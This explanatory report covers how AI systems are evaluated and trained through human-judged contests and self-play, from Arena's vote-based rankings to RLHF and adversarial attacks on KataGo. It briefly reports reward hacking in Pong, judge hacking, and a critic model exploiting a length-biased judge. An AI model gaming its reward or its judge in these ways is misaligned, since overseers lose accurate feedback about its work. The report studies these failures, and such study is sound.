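# Human-judged competition between AI systems as a way to evaluate and train them

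## What is a human-judged contest between AI systems?

In a human-judged contest between AI systems, two or more systems do the same task and a person decides which did it better. The best-known one runs on Arena, a public website that began as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, and two anonymous language models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, and the site then reveals the models' names (Arena, *How It Works*). In 2023 and 2024, visitors had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*).

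The two models are the contestants, the visitor is the judge and the vote is the verdict. The rules cover everything else, such as who pairs the contestants and what the judge may see. Arena draws the pair itself and, according to its *FAQ*, counts a vote towards the official ranking only if the judge cast it before learning the models' names. The contestants need not be different systems. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, and Huyen notes in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that both may come from the same model.

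Verdicts from many pairings can be combined to rank the contestants. Developers can also use verdicts in training, adjusting a model to produce more of what judges picked. Arena's votes serve both purposes, since the company publishes leaderboards and shares some of the feedback with model developers. A mistaken verdict probably does more harm in training, where it reinforces whatever won, than in a ranking, where it puts a model a little too high or too low.

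### Who settles the winner

Two programs can also compete at chess or Go, where the rules determine the winner without human judgment. Cohn, in *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems*, describes such games as a closed world, in that a short tutorial can cover everything about them except how to play well. A computer can therefore referee every game, which makes it practical to train a system through self-play, where it competes against copies or earlier versions of itself. Some tasks outside games can also be checked automatically. If a model writes a function to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a test program can feed it 15 and 20 and check that it returns 5.

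Nobody can write such a test for a good essay, so a person has to read both essays and choose. The essay that person prefers wins, even if the other is better, whereas checkmate in chess is a win by definition.

A third arrangement, often used because people are slow, replaces the human judge with another model. Huyen gives the example of a book summary, which a person may need hours to check and a model can check in seconds. Huyen also cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 agreed with human judges 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time. That is good enough for many purposes, but model judges have faults. In the same experiment, GPT-4 favoured its own answers, giving them a 10% higher win rate. Many model judges also lean towards the answer they see first, whereas people tend to lean towards the last. All three arrangements produce similar-looking win rates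 and league tables, which is perhaps why people confuse them. In this report, "judge" alone means a person.

### The imitation game

The idea of using human judgment to evaluate machines is older than the field of AI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a parlour game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, the interrogator talks to one machine and one person and tries to identify the person.

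The Loebner Prize, a contest of this kind held nearly every year from 1991 to 2019, gave money to the program that judges found most human-like. Cohn writes that the entrants arguably showed no important progress in AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, called the prize a publicity stunt.

Modern language models have since won the game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran 1,023 rounds in which a judge chatted for five minutes with a person and an AI system at once. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang, but only 36% of the time when it was given just a minimal instruction to pass as human. Changing the model's manner therefore doubled its win rate. The judges' habits help explain why, since they made small talk in 61% of games, tested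 knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their choice. Saying something strange to see how the other side reacted worked better, but few judges tried it.

In all of these contests the machine competes against a person, so they are precursors of the contest on Arena, not examples of it. But they share its main weakness, which is that a contestant wins by doing well on whatever the judge happens to look at.

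### Why people compare instead of scoring

A judge could also give each answer a mark out of ten instead of comparing answers. Huyen's objection is that a person who could not put a number on a song can still say which of two songs they like more. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) describes an early test of this idea at a 2007 workshop where research groups entered their translation programs for comparison. In one task, judges scored each translation on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for how much of the meaning survived. In another, they ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst. The judges had no guidance on how many errors separate a 3 from a 4 on the scales, and many invented their own rules of thumb.

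To see how far the judges agreed, the researchers used the kappa coefficient,

$$K = \frac{P(A) - P(E)}{1 - P(E)}$$

where *P(A)* is how often two judges agree and *P(E)* is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It came to 0.250 for fluency scores, 0.226 for meaning scores and 0.373 for ranking. Ranking was also faster, at 20 seconds a sentence against 26. One might suspect that ranking only looks better because it offers fewer possible answers. But when the researchers turned the scores into rankings after the fact, kappa rose only to 0.281 and 0.307, so asking for a comparison directly did seem to help. At the same workshop Vilar, Leusch and colleagues (2007), in *Human Evaluation of Machine Translation Through Binary System Comparisons*, reduced the task to its simplest form, with two sentences at a time and one choice between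 them.

Later results give comparison weaker support. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) reported that judges of paired translations agreed little with one another, or even with themselves when they saw the same pair twice. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, gave professional translators the same material in several formats. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement for Chinese to English was 0.218 when the translators marked errors in one translation at a time and 0.238 when they chose the better of two. For English to German, it rose only from 0.235 to 0.240. Agreement was higher when they marked errors with both translations in view, at 0.251 and 0.359 respectively. This was a hard test because the researchers deliberately paired systems of similar quality and the one-at-a-time method was already careful.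 Still, much of the benefit of comparison seems to come from examining two outputs closely together, and a quick choice captures only part of it.

Comparisons have a clearer advantage when judges' standards change over time. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; it averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend. Judges had raised their standard for a good enough answer, but they didn't need that standard to choose between two answers.

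However, the number of possible comparisons grows quickly as systems are added. With *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 45 for ten systems and 190 for twenty. *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) gives this growth as the reason the translation workshop eventually dropped ranking and had judges rate each translation with a slider from 0 to 100. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) dates the change to 2017. A verdict also doesn't show how large the difference was or whether the winner was any good.

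### Training on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a modest number of human comparisons could be used to train a system, not just to rank it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) acts step by step and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well it is doing. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. This works well in a video game, where the score can serve as the reward, but badly for a robot that should scramble an egg, because nobody knows how to write "a well-scrambled egg" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

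Their method gets the reward from people, in a loop whose three parts run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and the software cuts its behaviour into clips of one to two seconds.
2. A person watches two clips and says which is better, that they are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. In the last case the software discards the pair.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these verdicts, and the agent trains on the rewards it predicts.

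The reward model gives every moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total for the clip. If the totals for two clips are *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Equal totals give each side a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers so that these predictions fit the verdicts as closely as possible. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise wins and losses into strength scores. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

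Most of the judges were contractors who were given a one- or two-sentence description of the task, and they typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots learned to move nearly as well as robots trained on the real reward. Results were more uneven on seven Atari video games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward formula existed, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. People judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Needing so few judgments matters because people provide information slowly. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that human comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour.

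The two clips in each pair came from the same agent, so the contest was between samples of one system's behaviour. Developers of language models use the same approach with written answers instead of clips, and call it reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Atari games suited the experiment because they have a ground truth, a correct answer that the experimenters know without relying on the judge. The agent never saw the game's score, but the researchers did, so they could check whether pleasing the judge had also meant playing well. Most uses of human verdicts lack such a check. Huyen warns against settling some questions by vote, such as whether mobile phone radiation is linked to brain tumours. Users usually ask a model for a fact because they don't know it, so they are poorly placed to choose between two answers.

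The check exposed a problem in Pong when the reward model learned only from comparisons made at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to very long rallies. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task well. The comparisons in that test came from a program with access to the true score, so the errors came from the reward model and not the judge. Collecting new comparisons throughout training helps to correct such errors. When the agent exploits the judge's own errors, the problem is judge hacking, and more verdicts from the same judge may only confirm those errors.

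### Playing against an opponent

The agents in Christiano's experiment did not have to outwit an opponent. In other set-ups the contestants respond to each other, as in debate, where two AI systems argue before a less capable judge who picks the winner. In game theory, a contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, because an opponent could exploit any other strategy.

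A contest in which a judge picks one winner and one loser is zero-sum between the contestants. If training them against each other goes well, it pushes them towards an equilibrium, where neither can win more verdicts by changing its approach. Their answers at that equilibrium will be true and useful only if the judge rewards true and useful answers.

### What the judge cannot yet see

Huyen remarks that it is easier to tell who won a game of chess than how strong a single move was. Comparing two AI outputs is often like judging a single move. Two business plans or pieces of software can both look sound today, and the one that looks slightly better may turn out worse a year later. The horizon of a verdict is how far into the future the judge considers consequences.

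Even the Atari experiment gave some sign that it matters whether judges can see what an action will lead to. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level of Qbert, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that clips of a second or two from that game were too confusing to evaluate. Perhaps people could not see in them what was likely to follow. In the racing game Enduro, the agent did better when trained on human judgments than on the game's own score. An agent that drives at random rarely overtakes anyone, so the score gives it little to learn from, but the judges rewarded any progress towards passing a car, presumably because they could tell where it was leading. What happens to the rankings, and to the systems trained on the verdicts, when an output's value depends on consequences the judge cannot see, and what can be done about it?

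## What did self-play in games show?

A program that learns a game by playing needs an opponent of about its own strength. A beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, and an unbroken run of losses gives no hint of which moves were better than others. A beginner who always wins learns just as little. Self-play gets round this by using a copy of the program as the opponent. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

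1. The program plays a game against a copy of itself.
2. The rules determine who won.
3. Training makes the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely.
4. The improved program plays the next games, again against a copy of itself.

In self-play, the opponent improves whenever the program does, so the games stay close. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured this with language models that learned simple games. Early in self-play, the model won 52.3% of games against its version from 16 training steps before. Near the end it won 50.9%. A model that trained against one fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, won none of its games at first and 62.5% near the end, by which time it had found weaknesses it could exploit repeatedly. A steady win rate near 50% in self-play isn't evidence of progress, because a program that never improved would also win half its games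 against itself. That evidence has to come from other opponents or other tests.

### From backgammon to Go

Self-play had an early success in backgammon, a race in which two players roll dice and move pieces around a board. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes TD-Gammon, a neural network that estimated how a game would end from any position. It played both sides, scoring every legal move and choosing the best. It started with random settings, so its first games often lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves, while games between people typically take 50 to 60.

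The difficulty is that a game yields one result but contains dozens of moves that may have caused it. TD-Gammon compared each new estimate with the one before and used the difference to correct the earlier estimates:

$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

Here *w* stands for the network's adjustable numbers, *Y*ₜ for its estimate at move *t*, and α for a small step size. The gradient ∇*Y*ₖ gives the change in *w* that would raise the estimate for position *k*. If the estimated chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the formula lowers the estimates for the positions that led there. The number λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate, so the network learns from real outcomes as well as from its own estimates.

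The network had no built-in knowledge of strategy, but after 200,000 games it played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Once Tesauro added that program's hand-designed features, TD-Gammon surpassed all earlier backgammon programs. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

TD-Gammon also changed how experts played. For about 30 years, nearly all of them had answered certain opening rolls with the same risky move, but TD-Gammon rated another move higher. That move also did better in rollouts, in which a computer plays each option to the end thousands of times with different dice. TD-Gammon ran these rollouts itself, so they were not an independent test. Tournaments provided one when a few top players tried the new move and won, and the old move virtually disappeared. Experts had apparently misjudged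 the move for decades, and playing games to the end revealed the error.

Go has no dice and far more possible positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, then introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and knew only the rules. Its network gave two outputs for each position: a probability for every move, *p*, and a prediction of the result, *v*. Before each move, a search tried out 1,600 continuations and usually arrived at better move probabilities, π. When the game ended, the rules supplied the result *z*, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training then reduced

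$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term shrinks as the predicted result approaches the real one, and the second shrinks as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The third keeps θ, the network's adjustable numbers, small. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned less directly than in step 3 above. It copied the moves its search recommended, and used the games' winners to improve the predictions that guided the search.

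AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. The researchers also trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero played 44 million chess games in nine hours, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate them. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. The learning method was general, but each game needed its own network. *Learning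 to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

### How the result reaches move 30

If Black wins a game of Go at move 250, the training software labels the position at move 30 "Black won", as it does the position at move 249. No one has to judge whether move 30 was good. A single label is weak evidence, since Black may have won despite a poor move. But similar positions recur over millions of games, so the software gradually learns which moves tend to lead to losses. Ten hours into training, AlphaGo Zero favoured a weak way of playing in the corners, but it later switched to better ones without anyone pointing out the mistake.

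This works only if the game has a definite end. Backgammon reaches one even with random play, because pieces mostly move forwards. Tesauro warned that in games without dice, two untrained programs might repeat a cycle of moves forever and never receive a result. AlphaZero's developers counted chess games that ran too long as draws. A business plan has no final position, so its judge must decide when to stop examining it.

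The scorer must also be exact, and the players must be unable to influence it. In Go, the rules determine the score, and a player's style can't change it. But a human judge can respond to tone, length or confidence, as the judges in Jones and Bergen's imitation games did, and self-play can train a model to exploit those responses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one model play both a problem-solver and its critic, with a weaker model as judge. The judge favoured long answers, so the critic won almost every time until the researchers limited its word count.

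Finally, contests must be quick to repeat. Christiano and colleagues' judges needed three to five seconds per verdict. At that speed, a person working full-time would take about 18 to 31 years to judge each of AlphaZero's 44 million chess games once, and reading two long reports takes far longer than watching two short clips. Developers can let a reward model give most of the verdicts, including in self-play on human preferences, but then they no longer have an exact scorer.

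A human judge therefore always fails the second condition to some degree and nearly always fails the third. Whether the judge meets the first depends on the task, since a person can look at the result of a finished repair but often can't look at the result of advice.

### Going round in circles

Even when a game is scored exactly, a program that beats its latest copy has not necessarily improved. Suppose a program that plays rock-paper-scissors favours rock. Training against copies of itself teaches it to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version beats the one before, but the last is no better than the first. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, but practical self-play may not converge in games with such cycles.

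DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II, in a league designed to deal with this problem. AlphaStar's agents played against a pool of current and past versions, and against others whose task was to find their weaknesses. A trick that beats only the newest version helps less in such a pool, because older versions can still counter it. AlphaStar reached the game's grandmaster level in 2019. Wang and colleagues suggest that populations of this kind may be harder to exploit than plain self-play, but require more computing.

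Wang and colleagues found a circle at the highest level of Go, although some researchers had argued that games like Go become more orderly as skill increases, which would make circles matter less among very strong players. They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned through self-play. They trained an attacker on games against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it use that copy's network to predict replies. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring.

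A Go program's strength depends partly on how many steps of search, or visits, it makes before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo was much stronger than the best human players, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which would take over an hour a move on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Human amateurs could beat the attacker, which was poor at Go in general. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

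KataGo's own estimate of who was winning was wrong in these games, although the scorer made no mistakes. The estimate typically stayed above 99% in KataGo's favour for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. A program cannot search every line to the end, so it relies on a learned estimate of the positions where its search stops, and the attacker exploited an error in that estimate. Self-play had presumably left the error in place because copies of KataGo seldom built such rings against each other. Tesauro warned in 1995 that without dice to vary the positions, a program may explore a narrow part of the game and settle on a terrible strategy that works when it plays itself.

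### Attempts at defence

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions that contained the trap. The original attacker soon lost all 50 games against a defended network that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against that network when the network used 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns to train against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design had caused the blind spot. New attackers beat all three defences:

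| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Trap positions, December 2023 network | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trap positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trap positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 512 | 81% |
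| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | Ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the opponent capture two stones and then could not legally recapture. The other attacks were variations on the ring, which people find easy to handle once someone explains it.

The defences did make attacks harder. The ring attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when that network had 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. Stopping any one known attack also took little computing. But a new attack often took much less computing than the defence it defeated, and the separately trained attacker in the table needed less than 5% as much as the defender. Since changing the network's design had not helped, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the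 weakness comes from self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots.

They leave open whether a much larger and more varied set of attacks would close the gap. In their nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so more efficient ways to find attacks might help. The Go results are discouraging for judged contests, because one source of error remains even with perfect scoring, and a human judge adds another.

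### Language models at the games table

Liu and colleagues asked whether self-play on simple games could make a language model better at other tasks. One model played both sides in tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. It wrote out its reasoning before each move and received a reward only at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. One side can have a built-in advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. To avoid counting that advantage as skill, the researchers subtracted each side's average result from its reward. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning.

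They then gave the trained models eight tests, mostly in mathematics and science, that were unrelated to the games. The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0% to 44.5%, and that of a model twice its size rose from 39.5% to 49.6%. Both were base models, which have learned to predict text but have received little further training. Models that had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length improved much less, one by 2.0 points and another by 1.4.

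Self-play accounted for only part of the improvement. The researchers also trained the two Qwen models to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model, which raised their averages to 39.7% and 46.1%. For the larger model, imitation achieved about two thirds of the gain. Part of the rest may reflect a base model learning to set out its reasoning at all, which would explain why more fully trained models gained so little.

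Some reasoning habits seemed to carry over from games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model worked through a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, unsurprisingly, since that method suits poker better than algebra. This is more transfer than AlphaZero showed, probably because a language model uses written reasoning for every task.

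Models can also compete under exact scoring outside traditional games. In *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025) had six language models write questions for one another about what a piece of code would output. A computer ran the code to find the correct answer. The aim was to rank the models, not to train them, and weaker models could tell stronger ones apart. Although the models had no influence over how answers were scored, they could still gain an advantage by writing questions that suited their own abilities.

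## How do human votes become a ranking of models?

On Arena, one visitor decides each battle, whereas a computer settled every question in Gould and colleagues' tournament. Arena has to combine millions of visitors' votes, most of them about different requests, into a single ranking.

### One battle

After a visitor votes and sees the two models' names, Arena draws two new models for the next request, even in the same chat.

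LMArena, which renamed itself Arena in January 2026, explained that it shows new models more often to collect votes on them quickly, and top-voted ones more often so that visitors get good comparisons. Developers also enter unreleased models under codenames. If a developer later releases one, Arena marks its score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after the release.

Normally only the visitor who wrote the request judges a battle, so nobody knows whether a second person would have agreed. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026) describes a similar site for AI systems that operate a computer, where three people would judge each of a random share of battles to measure agreement.

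Some votes don't count towards the ranking. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site filters out votes from battles in which a model's identity leaked, and votes from people whose choices look arbitrary. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a four-day contest, held online and at a conference in San Francisco, that counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. The contest's checks removed nearly a quarter of the votes, leaving 1,291 of 1,685.

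On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 82 million votes and 10 million monthly users company-wide, a count that presumably includes its leaderboards for images, video and web design.

The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, many of which have never been compared directly because the site retires old models as developers withdraw them. Arena also cannot rank models simply by the share of battles they won. A model that faced mostly weak opponents would look better than it is, and the best models would look worse than they are because they face each other unusually often.

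### From votes to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gets round this by giving every model a score and predicting each battle from the difference between two scores. Arena uses the formula from Christiano and colleagues' reward model, but on the scale of Elo ratings, which chess players use:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

*R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the two scores. Only the units have changed, and one point in the earlier formula equals about 174 points here. A model that leads by 400 points should win ten battles for every one it loses, a win rate of 91%. A lead of 100 points gives about 64%, and 2 points gives 50.3%.

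Software finds the scores that would have made the actual votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. A 60% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 70 points, so A ends up about 140 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would win 69% of battles against C, even though the two have not been compared. If A later wins only 55% of its battles against C, no three scores can match all the results, so the software picks the scores that best fit them together. Scores also cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

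*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes two details of the older Chatbot Arena's calculation that affect the published scores. First, only differences between scores matter, so the site had to fix one score by hand, and it gave Mixtral 8x7B, an early open model, 1,114 points. Second, the site counted each win as two wins and each tie as one win and one loss, which pulls the scores of tied models closer together. The effect of ties is visible on the present leaderboard, where 29 points separated first place from tenth in mid-November 2026, compared with 36 in Arena's version without ties.

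Chess federations don't refit everyone's score after each game. They use Elo's update, which changes only the two players' ratings:

$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K\,(S - P)$$

*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, *P* is the predicted chance of winning, and *K* scales the rating change. With *K* = 4 and two equally rated models, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. A favourite with a 91% chance of winning gains about 0.4 points if it wins and loses about 3.6 if it doesn't.

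As Kovuru and Jannu explain, each update is a small step towards the same Bradley–Terry fit. An update takes milliseconds, but the result depends on the order of the votes, and the site cannot remove a vote later found to be invalid. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil add in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that scores updated one vote at a time never settle on the contestants' true strengths, whereas a fit to all the votes does, provided that such strengths exist. Elo gives more weight to recent games, which makes sense for a chess player, who may be improving, but a released language model usually doesn't change, so its early votes are as informative as its recent ones. Chatbot Arena switched from Elo updates to the full fit in December 2023.

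The full Bradley–Terry fit was accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons, according to a test reported by Michigan Engineering (2025). Researchers ranked models using part of the votes in two datasets and checked the rankings against the rest. When the numbers of comparisons were uneven, Glicko, a rating system related to Elo that also estimates how uncertain each rating is, gave more consistent results. On Arena, the numbers range from 819 votes for one model to 194,909 for another. LMArena's ranking software, Arena-Rank, reweights the votes to treat models with few battles fairly, but it is less clear how far this solves the problem.

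### What a lead of four points means

Arena publishes an error margin with each score. The rows below come from its text leaderboard in mid-November 2026. The last column applies the formula above to the difference in scores.

| Model | Score | Votes | Rank spread | Predicted wins for Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1526 ± 10 | 4,273 | 1–3 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1522 ± 5 | 20,779 | 1–3 | 50.6% |
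| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 1511 ± 6 | 12,696 | 1–8 | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1507 ± 6 | 15,793 | 3–10 | 52.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,469 | 3–10 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version (OpenAI) | 1288 ± 5 | 54,173 | 291–308 | 79.7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon's 4-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon amounts to about six more wins than an even split in a thousand battles. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points, so Argon could well be the stronger model.

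The rank spread expresses the same uncertainty in places instead of points. According to Arena's explanation of its ranking method, a model's worst possible place is the one it would hold if its true score were at the bottom of its range and every other model's were at the top. Carbon's range runs from 1516 to 1536. Argon could be as high as 1527 and Muse Wonder as high as 1517, but Claude Opus 5.5 reaches only 1513, so Carbon's worst place is third. Arena treats models with overlapping spreads as tied, so Muse Wonder, listed third, was tied with both Google models above it and with several models below it.

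More votes shrink the margins of error, but slowly. If two models are 100 points apart, it takes about 50 decisive battles between them to distinguish the difference from chance. If they are 4 points apart, it takes about 29,000. Votes on battles with other models also help, but Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,273 votes in all. By 22 November its lead had grown to 7 points, which predicts that it wins 51% of battles. On software requests, Arena put it 1 point ahead that day, which predicts one more win than an even split in about 700 battles.

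The last row of the table is also surprising, because the formula gives GPT-4, then more than three and a half years old, one win in five against the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon. The two models have probably never been compared directly, so the figure depends on a long chain of battles involving other models and may be inaccurate. But it's plausible that an old model can answer many everyday requests well, so visitors choose between the answers by taste.

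### Subtracting known biases

An error margin accounts only for chance in which requests and visitors a model got, so it misses any voting habit that pushes many votes in the same direction. Collecting more votes won't remove this bias, but Arena can estimate its effect and take it out of the scores if it knows about the habit and has recorded when it applies.

In Arena's direct chat, a visitor picks a single model to talk to. In March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and in May it began counting the votes. These votes were biased towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same company as the one the visitor had been talking to.

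Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit. One way to write the result is

$$P(\text{left wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_L - R_R + b x + c z)/400}}$$

Here *x* is 1 for a battle inside a direct chat and 0 otherwise. The variable *z* is 1 if only the left model comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier turns, −1 if only the right model does, and 0 otherwise. The software estimates *b* and *c* together with all the scores, but the leaderboard shows only the scores, *R*. Suppose the left answer wins 52% of direct-chat battles between equally good models. Then *b* would be about 14 points, and a win on the left would raise a model's score less than a win on the right. Fourteen points is more than three times first place's lead over second.

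If neither bias were corrected, position would mostly add noise, provided each model appears on the left half the time. The company bias would consistently favor companies whose models people already chat with most, so a company's popularity would raise its models in the ranking.

The correction assumes that the bias is equally strong for every model and every request, which is unlikely to be exactly true. It also requires deciding what counts as bias. After a conversation with another model from the same company, a model may win because the visitor is used to how that company's models write, or because it continues the conversation better. The fit subtracts the advantage in both cases. Arena uses the same technique to adjust for the style of answers, where bias is even harder to distinguish from merit.

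The May change also altered what the leaderboard measures. Battles inside direct chats follow earlier conversation and involve longer, harder requests and more coding. A score summarises how a model did on a particular mix of requests, so it can change when the mix changes, even if the model and the voters stay the same. The choice of requests also affects how far apart the models look. In November 2025 the site introduced a ranking based only on the most expert-level 5.5% of requests, and reported that these separate the models more sharply.

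### How few votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues asked how many votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change the top model. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote had moved the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the full ranking. Any change found this way is real because the recomputed ranking confirms it, but the method can miss some vulnerable rankings.

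Removing two of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes (0.003%) was enough for GPT-4-0125-preview to lose first place to GPT-4-1106-preview, an earlier version of the same model. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Both of the decisive votes were upsets, in which GPT-4-1106-preview lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. A surprising result moves a score more than an expected one, just as a favourite loses more points than an equal would in Elo's update. A careless vote therefore does more harm in a lopsided battle than in a close one. The researchers used GPT-5.1 to inspect the two votes, and it classed both as untypical of what users prefer.

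They ran the same check on other sets of comparisons:

| Contest | Who decided the result | Removals needed to change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Rules of the game | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena | A model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.171% |
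| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.253% |
| MT-bench | A model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

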